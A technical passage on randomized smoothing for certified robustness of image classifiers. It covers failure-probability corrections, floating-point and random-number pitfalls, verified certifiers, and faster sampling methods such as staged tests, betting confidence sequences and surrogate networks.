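Some users need every certificate in a test set to be true. Running Certify at α = 0.001 per input does not guarantee this for a large test set. If each of 50,000 inputs independently had the full 0.001 chance of a false certificate, at least one false certificate would be practically certain.

The standard correction divides the failure probability among the inputs. The chance of at least one false certificate is at most the sum of the chances for the individual inputs, whether or not the errors are independent. For a total of at most 0.001 across 50,000 inputs, each input gets α = 0.001/50,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁸.

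This costs little, because the required sample count depends only on the logarithm of α. The table shows the effect with 100,000 samples, and the number of samples needed to bring the largest certifiable radius back to 3.81σ:

| α per input | Largest radius | Radius if 99,000 samples agree | Samples to restore 3.81σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.81σ | 2.29σ | 100,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.57σ | 2.26σ | 257,000 |
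| 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.39σ | 2.23σ | 500,000 |

These figures are relevant to the argument for deterministic certificates in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The paper says that smoothing typically keeps its false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that even this is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more noisy images.

The second part of this argument is weak. Cutting α by a factor of 50,000 requires only about 2.6 times as many samples to keep the largest certifiable radius the same. If the number of samples stays at 100,000, an ordinary image loses only about 1% of its radius. The extra sampling can still matter, since at the speeds Cohen and colleagues reported, certifying the ImageNet validation set would take about 164 GPU-days instead of about 64.

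The number of samples needed depends far more on the radius than on α. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 73,000 unanimous samples even if the user accepted a failure probability α of one in ten.

Hu and colleagues are right that no finite number of samples brings α to zero, so smoothing can't satisfy a rule that requires certainty. But at α = 10⁻¹⁵, a software bug is far more likely than unlucky sampling to cause a false certificate.

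### A lower bound on true certified accuracy

People usually want to know how many inputs are truly certified, and can tolerate a few false certificates. Most papers report what Cohen and colleagues call approximate certified accuracy, which is "approximate" because a few of the certificates it counts may be false.

Cohen and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. Suppose Y of m test inputs pass at a radius chosen in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

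true certified accuracy ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

The derivation starts from the inputs that should fail because the smoothed classifier gets them wrong or isn't robust at that radius. Each of these passes with probability at most α. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds sums of independent random variables, then limits how many pass in total. In the formula, α covers the expected number of false passes, and the next two terms allow for more than that occurring by chance. The α term counts every input, but only those that should fail can produce a false pass, so dividing by 1 − α corrects for the difference.

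For ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, the approximate certified accuracy was 49% on 500 images. With α = ρ = 0.001, the formula gives

(0.490 − 0.001 − 0.0053 − 0.0046) / 0.999 ≈ 0.480.

The true certified accuracy on those images is therefore at least 48.0%, with 99.9% confidence. Cohen and colleagues plotted both figures at every radius for this noise level and found that the curves almost overlapped, so they reported the approximate figure elsewhere.

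Part of the one-point gap arises because Bernstein's inequality is loose. Under the exact binomial distribution, the probability of at most 4 false passes among 500 inputs is more than 99.9%, which gives a lower bound of 48.2%. The correction is also smaller for larger test sets. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, an approximate accuracy of 42% becomes a lower bound of 41.8%.

The bound covers only the random noise drawn by Certify, not the choice of test images, which is a larger source of uncertainty here. If the 500 ImageNet images were a random sample, an accuracy of 49% would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the correction for false certificates.

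Bernstein's inequality also requires separate noise for each input. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, suggest drawing the noise once and reusing it for every image to save time. Each image still has its own α, so the expected number of false certificates doesn't change, and neither does the correction for all inputs at once. But a single unlucky draw can now produce many false certificates. In the extreme case of 10,000 identical images, either all the certificates are false or none are. With shared noise, the formula for true certified accuracy is no longer valid.

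### How users lose the stated α

The guarantee applies to one planned run of Certify. It no longer holds if the user repeats the run or changes the settings in response to the results.

Rerunning Certify until it returns a certificate is the simplest mistake, because each run adds another chance of a false certificate. For a tied input, that chance is about 0.001 per run, so the chance of at least one false certificate is about 1% over 10 runs, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. Keeping the largest radius from several runs also raises the chance of a false certificate. A user who plans ten runs should set the failure probability of each to a tenth of the total they will accept.

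Choosing the noise level σ separately for each image causes a similar problem. If someone certifies an image at four noise levels and keeps the largest radius, the failure probability can reach 4α. A smaller α can correct for this, but it doesn't help if the deployed system also chooses σ anew for every image. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, and the certificate covers only one of them. An attacker's perturbation may change the choice of σ, and the system would then use a classifier that the certificate doesn't cover.

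Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by using one noise level for a whole test set, but they reported the best of three noise levels at each ImageNet radius, which slightly favours lucky results. Dividing ρ by three in the formula above corrects for this and lowers the bound from 48.0% to 47.8%.

The radius for a single image can be chosen afterwards, because a certificate at one radius also covers every smaller radius. But the lower bound on certified accuracy holds only for one radius fixed in advance. Someone who wants the bounds at ten radii to hold together should divide ρ by ten, which lowers the bound in the ImageNet example to 47.7%.

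Reusing the same noise for every input can also break the guarantee, which assumes that the input doesn't depend on the noise. An attacker who learns the noise can search for an input on which it gives a misleading count. Drawing fresh noise after each input arrives prevents this.

The base classifier must also treat every noisy copy independently. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class from then on. Certify would receive 100,000 identical answers and return the largest possible radius, even though the classifier would later switch to the other class. A more realistic case is a network with batch normalisation left in training mode. It rescales each image using averages over the whole batch, so its answer for one noisy copy depends on the others.

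### Biased random numbers

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the noise follows the stated Gaussian distribution. If it doesn't, the samples estimate the wrong probability, and drawing more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

Suppose the noise has half its stated standard deviation σ, and the base classifier is linear with its boundary at distance σ from the input. With correct noise, p_A would be 0.841 and the certified radius would be σ, exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example. With the narrower noise, 97.7% of the copies fall on the correct side, so Certify returns a radius close to 2σ, twice that distance.

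Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker could cause such errors deliberately. Their first attack replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from another distribution, such as Laplace. This greatly distorted the results but was fairly easy to detect.

Their second attack targeted the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. The generator produces 64-bit integers, which a separate step converts into Gaussian noise. In the standard method, eight bits determine the slice of the bell curve, one bit sets the sign, and the rest determine the position within the slice. Tampering with a single bit can therefore change the shape of the noise distribution.

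Dahiya and colleagues altered one in every 64 bits of a random number generator's output, which made the measured robustness too high or too low by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. The attack requires access to the generator, so it isn't evidence that ordinary generators produce false certificates. But it does mean that passing a general randomness test isn't enough to show that the noise is suitable for certification.

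### Rounding errors in smoothing

Rounding errors can also make a smoothing certificate false, even when the random number generator works properly. The proof behind the certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits (about seven decimal digits in single precision), and they round the result of every addition.

Voráček and Hein used this rounding to build a classifier with false certificates. The classifier takes a single number x, subtracts a = 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x and class 0 otherwise. It would always return class 1 in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it returns class 0 whenever rounding changes the result.

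When Voráček and Hein added noise to the input a, the classifier returned class 1 for essentially every noisy copy. When they added the same noise to the input 0, it returned class 1 for only 46% of the copies, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there. Yet with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, even though 0 is only 0.82 away. Unlucky sampling did not cause this error, and using more samples would produce an even larger false radius.

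The same trick works on images when the classifier checks all 3,072 values at once. Voráček and Hein raised 512 randomly chosen values in every CIFAR-10 test image by 1/255, an ℓ2 change of less than 0.09. The classifier returned class 1 for nearly all noisy copies of each original image, enough to certify a radius of 3.81 at σ = 1, but for at most 20% of the noisy copies of the altered image.

Voráček and Hein also constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, grouped into two classes. Each image nevertheless had an adversarial example within distance 1. A standard network with only linear layers and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) can implement such a classifier. They warn that a dishonest company could combine it with an ordinary network to pass a certification test on known images. They compare this to the diesel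 scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test and reduced their emissions during it.

Smoothing works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap, so counts at one image carry information about the other. Rounding can almost eliminate this overlap. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found a second value, at most 2/255 away, such that at least 1% of the first value's noisy results could not have come from the second. If half of the values in a CIFAR-10 image are changed in this way, the probability that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the changed image is at most about 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or 2 in 10 million. A classifier that detects the difference can give unrelated answers for the two images.

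To fix this, they round each noisy image to a fixed grid of pixel values before classifying it. They draw the rounded noise directly from random integers, using probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding floating-point noise. Neighbouring inputs then have the same set of possible noisy images. In the one-number example, the new procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is consistent with the other class being at distance 0.82.

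The correction barely changed certified accuracy for ordinary classifiers. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with the new procedure and 60.2% with the standard one. When noise was reused across images, certification took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 seconds for the standard procedure. With fresh noise for each image, it took 31.7 seconds. I think the small difference in accuracy is good evidence that rounding rarely matters for honestly trained networks, but a user who receives a network from someone with a reason to cheat can't rely on that evidence.

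The new sampler has a small error of its own because it uses 64-bit random integers. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the chance that any noise value is wrong is below 4 in a million. This is negligible next to α = 0.001, but almost 200 times as large as the α = 2 × 10⁻⁸ needed to cover 50,000 inputs at once. Voráček and Hein point out that the procedure can detect any sample that might be affected and count it against the certificate, which is worthwhile when α is very small.

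### Rounding and bugs in deterministic certifiers

Deterministic certificates have no sampling error, but they also rely on computer arithmetic. Voráček and Hein cite two demonstrations from 2021 in which rounding led verifiers that use exact logical or optimisation solvers to issue false certificates. They consider this fixable, because a verifier can track the largest possible rounding error at each step.

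In networks with a small Lipschitz constant, rounding errors are an estimated 10⁻⁸ or so per layer in single precision, and they stay small because these networks don't amplify them much. The same approach fails for the deep networks that people usually smooth. The standard upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants range from about 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰, which is too large to rule out that a tiny rounding error could change the answer.

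The deterministic certifier that Tobler and colleagues fooled by rescaling a network's weights also had a bug that made it certify, at any radius, any input whose class scores were all equal. An attacker could find such an input by searching for one with all scores at zero. A separate rounding fault made the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with very small weights, which would mean that no perturbation could change the scores.

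Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about a program's code. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output, the output is robust according to their mathematical definition. The program calculates with exact fractions and rounds only where the proof accounts for the error. It first computes an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constants, which it can then use for every input:

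| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Loss compared with unverified certifier | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 95.40% | 0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.22 points | 19 hours |

After this one-time computation, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds on a laptop. The verified certifier lost very little accuracy on the networks it could handle. Its greater limitation was that it could handle only simple networks, with fully connected layers, ReLU activations and no bias terms (constants added in each layer). Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of unperturbed images correctly. They note that more advanced networks had reached 78.1% certified accuracy at the same radius, but with unverified certifiers.

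The proof behind a certificate assumes exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. A certificate could therefore be false for the program that users run even if it is correct for the mathematical network.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses the Lipschitz constant of the network in exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far the computed scores can differ from the exact ones, for every input within the certified radius. The second bound is needed because, strictly speaking, a network running in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, since rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The margin between the top two scores must be large enough to cover both the change allowed by the Lipschitz constant and the floating-point error.

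The method also accounts for rounding inside the certifier by computing the bounds in double precision and tracking the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than the earlier approach. The new certifier rejected every input for which the paper had shown an existing certificate to be false. Certified accuracy fell only slightly on all the networks except those for CIFAR-10.

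## Ways to certify with fewer samples

Certify evaluates the network on 100,000 noisy copies of every image, although a few hundred would be enough for many of them. The methods that reduce this number differ most in the guarantee they give. With staged sampling, confidence sequences or a randomized form of the Clopper–Pearson bound, the chance of a false certificate is still at most α for every input. A surrogate network trained to predict the outcome of the sampling has a weaker guarantee, which holds only if new inputs resemble the ones used to calibrate it. Laplace-bridged smoothing replaces the sampling with an approximation that has no bound on its error.

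The savings are largest when the user only needs to know whether one fixed radius R holds, which Voráček calls by far the most common setting in the robustness literature. The radius holds if p_A is above Φ(R/σ), which is 0.841 when R = σ. If 99% of an image's noisy copies return A, a small sample is enough to show that p_A is above 0.841, even though it would give only a rough estimate of p_A.

### Testing one radius in stages

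Drawing more samples whenever the bound is too low would break the guarantee, just as rerunning Certify would. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) avoid this by fixing in advance how many times they compute the bound. They use s stages of increasing size, each with fresh samples and a failure probability of α/s, so the total failure probability is at most α.

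After each stage except the last, the procedure can certify the radius, give up or continue. It gives up when an upper confidence bound on p_A is below the threshold. A second parameter, β, limits the chance of giving up on an image whose p_A meets the threshold, an error that leaves the image uncertified but cannot produce a false certificate.

Horváth and colleagues give the exact counts for σ = R = 0.25, α = 0.001 and β = 0.0001:

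| Stage | Fresh samples | Give up if A answers are below | Certify if A answers are at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 795 | 880 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 8,270 | 8,538 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 105,607 | 105,607 |

For an image with p_A = 0.95, the classifier returns A about 950 times in the first stage, which is almost always enough to certify the image. An image with p_A = 0.85 usually goes through all three stages and uses 136,000 samples, 36% more than Certify would. The last stage gets only a third of the failure probability, which makes its bound slightly looser, so it needs more than 100,000 samples to keep the largest certifiable radius at 3.81σ. About 116,000 would be enough.

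Horváth and colleagues tested four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. They used networks trained on noisy images in the ordinary way, and others trained with an extra penalty for answering differently on different noisy copies (consistency training):

| Radius | Training | Certified accuracy | Images reaching the last stage | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
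| 0.25 | ordinary | 60.0% | 3.0% | 20-fold |
| 0.25 | consistency | 66.0% | 1.8% | 34-fold |
| 0.75 | ordinary | 30.2% | 10.2% | 5.9-fold |
| 0.75 | consistency | 46.4% | 10.0% | 5.3-fold |

A few hard images account for most of the remaining samples. In the first row, the average is about 4,900 samples per image, and about 3,600 of these come from the 3% of images that reach the last stage. Adding stages helps for the same reason. With two stages, of 1,000 and 110,000 samples, the reduction in that row was only 10-fold.

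The paper's best-known figure, a 55-fold reduction, is for an ensemble of ten networks at radius 0.25. The introduction calls this a reduction in mean certification time, but in the detailed results the number of samples fell 55-fold and the time fell 67-fold. An ensemble averages the class scores of several networks. The average varies less under noise than any single network's scores, which usually raises p_A and makes a given radius easier to prove.

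Each noisy copy needs up to ten network evaluations. Horváth and colleagues reduce this number by stopping after five networks if all five agree. At radius 0.25, the ensemble used about 1,800 noisy copies and 15,000 network evaluations per image, which is about 15% of the evaluations Certify needs with a single network. At radius 0.75, the reduction in samples was only 5.7-fold.

Using extra evaluations to run a better classifier can also increase the certified radius more than using them to draw more samples. For one image, Horváth and colleagues modelled replacing a single network with an ensemble of 50, which raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Drawing 50 times as many samples with the single network raised it by 28%. The ensemble has to be trained first, but only once.

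### Bounds that hold at every sample count

With stages, the user must still choose a few sample counts in advance. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval for p_A after every sample. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain p_A, so the user can stop as soon as the current interval is enough to decide whether to certify the input.

The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't guarantee the stated failure probability if sampling can stop early based on the results so far. Park and colleagues used, as a comparison method, a procedure that checks up to ten times whether more samples would noticeably improve the radius, then computes the bound as if the final sample count had been fixed from the start. Its true failure probability could be up to ten times the stated one.

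Voráček gives two ways to build a valid sequence. The simpler one computes a new interval only when the sample count reaches a power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on). The k-th interval gets a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues. With α = 0.001, the first interval gets 0.0005, the tenth (at 1,024 samples) gets about 0.000009, and the seventeenth (at 131,072) gets about 0.000003.

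With these small shares of α, the seventeenth interval needs only about 1.8 times as many samples as a single planned test would when the answers are unanimous. Checking after every sample would divide α among far more intervals. Checking only at powers of two adds to log(1/α) a term that grows like log log n, the slowest growth possible for a confidence sequence. However, the method may then take 2,048 samples when 1,100 would have been enough. In the experiments, Voráček therefore computed a new interval each time the sample count had grown by 10%.

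### Betting against a value of p_A

Voráček's other construction treats the samples as coin tosses in a betting game. Suppose someone claims a coin is fair and offers bets that pay double the stake. A player starts with 1 unit and, before each toss, divides everything they have between heads and tails. If the coin is fair, no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the player's wealth ever reaches 1,000 is then at most one in a thousand. A player who reaches 1,000 can therefore reject the claim, with a failure probability of at most 0.001. The inequality covers the whole game, so the player can stop at any time.

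If the coin lands heads 51% of the time and the player always puts 51% of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails, each toss raises or lowers that wealth by 2%. Wealth grows by about 2% per hundred tosses and reaches 1,000 after about 34,500. (Voráček gives 4% growth, which comes from treating a 2% loss as division by 1.02.) If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the player puts 60% on heads, the bias is ten times as large and about 340 tosses are enough, roughly a hundredth as many.

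For certification, "heads" means that the network returns A, and the statement to reject is that p_A equals some value p. A bet on heads pays 1/p times the stake and a bet on tails pays 1/(1 − p), so the game is fair if p is correct. The player doesn't know the true p_A and estimates it from the answers so far, as

(number of A answers + ½) / (number of samples + 1).

The added ½ keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1, where a single surprising answer would reduce the player's wealth to zero. A value p leaves the interval once the wealth in its game reaches 1/α.

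Each value of p has its own game, but the stakes don't depend on p, so one record of the answers determines the wealth in all the games. The values of p not yet rejected always form an interval, and a short numerical search finds its ends. For a fixed radius, the user can also compute in advance how many A answers are enough at each sample count.

Voráček compared both constructions with the four-stage scheme on CIFAR-10, using a network smoothed at σ = 1. The table shows the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image was robust at a given radius:

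| Radius | Four stages | Powers-type sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Betting used 73%, 40% and 54% fewer samples than the stages. The saving depends on the network, and fell to 47%, 27% and 17% when Voráček repeated the experiment with a retrained model. Time can also fall by a smaller percentage than the number of samples. At radius 1.25, the time per image fell only from 0.23 to 0.17 seconds.

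*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* includes a separate measurement of the betting method, with larger networks and σ = 0.5. Using the betting method instead of a fixed 100,000 samples cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. For networks trained on noisy images, certified accuracy at radii from 0 to 1 differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two methods. This is good evidence that a user who only needs to know whether a prediction is certified at a fixed radius can save 80% to 90% of the computation and keep the guarantee.

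### A randomized Clopper–Pearson bound

The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound often uses only part of the allowed failure probability α. With two samples and α = 0.05, for example, the lower bound is at most 0.224, so if the true p_A is 0.5, the bound has no chance of being wrong.

Voráček's randomized version draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1, and takes as the lower bound the value of p at which

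P(more than k A answers) + W · P(exactly k A answers) = α.

Setting W = 1 gives the ordinary bound, and smaller values of W give a higher one. The chance of error is now exactly α for every p_A. Voráček proved that no other valid bound is better at excluding values below the true p_A.

The randomized bound helps mainly when all the answers are the same. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, it raises the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ if W = 0.5 and to 3.91σ if W = 0.1. The gain at W = 0.5 is equivalent to drawing 11% more samples. The bound also turns the sudden drop at the end of a certified-accuracy curve into a gradual decline. If 99,000 of an image's 100,000 answers are A, the radius grows by less than 0.001σ, so the method saves almost no samples on ordinary images.

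The certified radius can even be infinite, because the lower bound is 1 when all the answers agree and W is 0.001 or less. Such a certificate is false for nearly any real network. The guarantee still holds because it allows one false certificate in a thousand, but a user would probably want to cap the radius. The guarantee also requires the user to draw W only once per certificate. Redrawing W until the radius is large would break the guarantee in the same way as rerunning Certify.

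### Choosing a sample count for each image

A user who wants each image's own radius, instead of a yes or no at a fixed one, can't stop sampling as early. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, let the user choose how much radius to give up. Their method draws a small pilot sample to compute a rough interval for p_A, then looks up the smallest sample count whose expected radius is within the chosen distance, for example 0.05, of the radius that 100,000 samples would give. The lookup table doesn't depend on the network or the dataset, so users need to compute it only once for each noise level and set of limits.

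The table assigns more samples to images with a high p_A, whose radius is very sensitive to small changes in the bound because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. In one example, a uniform rule assigns 50,000 samples each to an image with p_A = 0.51 and one with p_A = 0.99. The new rule assigns 35,000 to the first and 65,000 to the second, which reduces the largest loss of radius from 0.0075 to 0.0042.

On ImageNet with σ = 1.0 and a permitted loss of 0.05, total certification time fell from 962 to 250 minutes. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when Chen and colleagues gave every image the same reduced number of samples for the same total time. The method can assign no further samples to images whose radius was already below 0.05, so certified accuracy at small radii falls slightly.

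Park and colleagues tested a similar rule on CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 10,000 samples per image. Allowing a 1% loss of radius reduced the average to 5,883 samples, and allowing 5% reduced it to 2,373. The share of images correctly classified and certified at any radius stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the share when every image used 10,000 samples.

The guarantee of Chen and colleagues' method is slightly flawed. The method uses the pilot answers to choose the sample count, then counts them again in the final bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes a sample count chosen independently of the answers, so the stated α isn't strictly correct. The effect is probably small, and drawing an entirely new final sample removes it, but this requires extra samples to replace the pilot's.

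A confidence sequence can do a similar job with a full guarantee, by sampling until the interval for p_A is narrow enough. In Voráček's tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 99.9% confidence, this took about 21,000 samples on average for an interval of width 0.03 and about 200,000 for a width of 0.01. Sampling in stages took 81,000 and 769,000, respectively. Early stopping is therefore much less useful for computing a precise radius than for a yes-or-no decision.

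### Reusing a certificate for a modified network

Developers often change a network after certifying it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits to make it run faster. The old certificates don't cover the new network. Ugare and colleagues proposed incremental certification in 2024 to avoid certifying the new network from scratch. Park and colleagues describe the approach as reusing information across related classifiers. It still needs evaluations on noisy inputs, but the old results can replace some of them.

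The old network's p_A can help certify the new network when the two rarely give different answers. If their answers differ on at most a fraction d of the noisy copies, the new network's p_A is at least the old p_A minus d. Estimating d takes few samples when d is close to zero, because a count of rare events varies little.

Suppose the old network returned A on 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image, and the old and new networks agree on all 1,000 copies used to compare them. With α = 0.001 split equally between the two bounds, the old p_A is at least 0.989 and d is at most 0.0076, which certifies a radius of about 2.08σ for the new network. Certifying the new network from scratch with 1,000 samples, 990 of which return A, would give 1.98σ. If the networks disagree on three copies, reusing the old certificate gives 1.96σ, which is worse than starting from scratch. The approach therefore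 needs a new network that agrees with the old one on nearly every noisy copy, and a stored certificate for the same image at the same noise level.

### Approximating the effect of the noise

A 2026 paper introduced Laplace-bridged smoothing, which runs the network once on the clean image instead of on noisy copies. The method computes how the network's internal features would respond to very small changes in the pixels, then assumes that they respond in the same proportion to noise of any size. Under this assumption, Gaussian noise on the pixels gives an approximately Gaussian distribution of class scores. The method also adds some variation to account for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.

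A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities that add up to 1. The method draws 100,000 such lists, counts how often A has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count. Each draw takes little compute because it is only a list of ten or a thousand numbers.

The reported speed-ups over standard smoothing are large:

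| Device and model | Standard smoothing | Laplace-bridged smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| A100, CIFAR-10, 110-layer network | 9.8 s | 0.7 s |
| A100, ImageNet, vision transformer | 123.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, CIFAR-10, 110-layer network | 91.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4, CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s |

The guarantee is lost because the Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution, while the smoothed classifier depends on the network's actual outputs on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* includes a theorem that limits the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the Gaussian it replaces. The limit contains an unspecified constant, so a user can't subtract it from the bound on p_A. The theorem also doesn't cover the error from treating the network as linear.

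That error is likely to be large. The linear approximation is accurate for small noise, but with σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, while the largest radius in the paper's main ℓ2 results is 1.0.

The paper itself reports a certified accuracy of 75.2% at radius 1.0 for Laplace-bridged smoothing at σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. For that to be correct, the network should return the correct class on at least 97.7% of the noisy copies of each certified image. Standard smoothing, which runs the network on real noisy copies, certified 0.8% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0, also with a network trained without noise. At radius 0, Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 85.4% and standard smoothing 8.4%.

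This gap probably exists because the approximation greatly overestimates p_A, though the paper presents it as an advantage of a method that doesn't need training on noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues found that networks trained without noise usually fail on heavily noisy images, and 100,000 real evaluations are much stronger evidence than a linear approximation. Most of the reported certificates are almost certainly false for the smoothed classifier. They wouldn't hold for the base classifier either, because attackers can usually change an ordinarily trained network's answer with a perturbation far smaller than 1.0.

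### Training a network to predict the vote

RRISE, a method by Park and colleagues, does the sampling before deployment. It runs the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and records the share of copies assigned to each class. It then trains a surrogate, a copy of the base classifier with a retrained final layer, to predict these shares from the clean image. At deployment, one evaluation of the surrogate gives a predicted class and a predicted top-class probability, q_A.

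An earlier surrogate method, Accelerated Smoothing, used such predictions without a formal guarantee. RRISE adds a calibration step. On a separate set of images it compares each q_A with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from real samples, and it chooses an offset δ large enough to cover most of the overestimates. The certified radius for a new image is

R = σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ).

Park and colleagues prove that q_A − δ is no higher than the true p_A with probability at least 75% when the total failure level is 0.25. This level is 250 times the usual α of 0.001, and they used it in their main results for both RRISE and the sampling methods they compared it with.

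With Certify, the bound α on the failure probability holds separately for every input, including one that an attacker has chosen. The RRISE guarantee holds only on average over new images drawn from the same source as the calibration images, so failures could be concentrated in one type of image or among the images that get certificates. An attacker can also search for images on which the surrogate overestimates p_A, and the guarantee does not cover these.

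The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's prediction. If an attacker perturbs a certified image within its radius, the smoothed classifier's prediction should stay the same, but the surrogate's may change. The surrogate is an ordinary network evaluated once on the perturbed image, so it may be as easy to attack as any other network.

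Stricter failure levels require larger offsets, and these soon rule out useful certificates. Since q_A can't exceed 1, the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), and there is none once δ reaches 0.5. For the offsets that Park and colleagues report, this gives:

| Total failure level | CIFAR-10: δ | CIFAR-10: largest radius (σ = 0.25) | CIFAR-100: δ | CIFAR-100: largest radius (σ = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
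| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.57 | none |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.76 | none |

For comparison, 10,000 samples at σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of up to 0.80 with a failure probability of 0.1%.

The reported certified accuracy doesn't fit these offsets. On CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, the accuracy is 33.91% at all four levels, including the two where no certificate is possible. The figures were probably computed without subtracting δ. This casts doubt on the main result, that RRISE comes within 0.84 percentage points of sampling. But for CIFAR-10 at the 25% level, the offset is so small that the comparison may still be roughly right.

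The saving also depends on how many images the system will certify. Preparing the training data for CIFAR-10 takes 500 million network evaluations, as many as certifying 50,000 images with 10,000 samples each. Park and colleagues estimate that the break-even point against methods that adapt the sample count is about 180,000 to 210,000 images. If a betting sequence needed 2,000 samples on average to test a fixed radius, the break-even point would be about 250,000 images.

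RRISE could still be useful for monitoring, for example to estimate which images in a large stream are probably robust. A system could then run sampling on the cases that matter. RRISE can't replace Certify where each certificate must hold against an attacker.

### The limits of early stopping

Early stopping saves most on images far from the threshold. The table shows roughly how many samples a betting method needs to certify R = σ, where the threshold is 0.841, with α = 0.001. The middle column is for an ideal player who knows p_A from the start, and the last is for one who has to learn it from the answers, as in Voráček's method:

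| True p_A | Samples if p_A is known | Samples if p_A is learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 170 |
| 0.90 | 480 | 720 |
| 0.85 | 24,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.843 | 670,000 | 1.4 million |

An image exactly at the threshold would normally keep the method sampling forever, so a practical system needs a maximum sample count and has to abstain when it reaches that limit. The average number of samples therefore depends heavily on how many images lie close to the threshold. A low average doesn't guarantee a fast answer for every image, and an attacker who can submit images near the threshold can force the system to use the maximum each time.

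Large radii still require many samples with early stopping, because the option to stop sooner doesn't make a run of unanimous answers stronger evidence. Certifying 4σ at α = 0.001 takes at least 218,000 unanimous answers, and Voráček's betting method needs about 440,000 because it has to estimate p_A as it samples. It can still reject an image with p_A = 0.99 at this radius after a few hundred samples, so at large radii early stopping saves time on images that fail but takes longer on images that pass.

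## Computing a deterministic bound, and where its cost falls

There are two main ways to compute a deterministic bound. Designers can build a network whose Lipschitz constant L they know in advance, so each certificate takes a single evaluation. Or they can take an existing network and compute, separately for each input, how far its scores can move, which may take milliseconds or may not finish in any reasonable time.

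### From single layers to a certified radius

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector doesn't affect the distance between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, which is the largest singular value of W. ReLU and most other common activations have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

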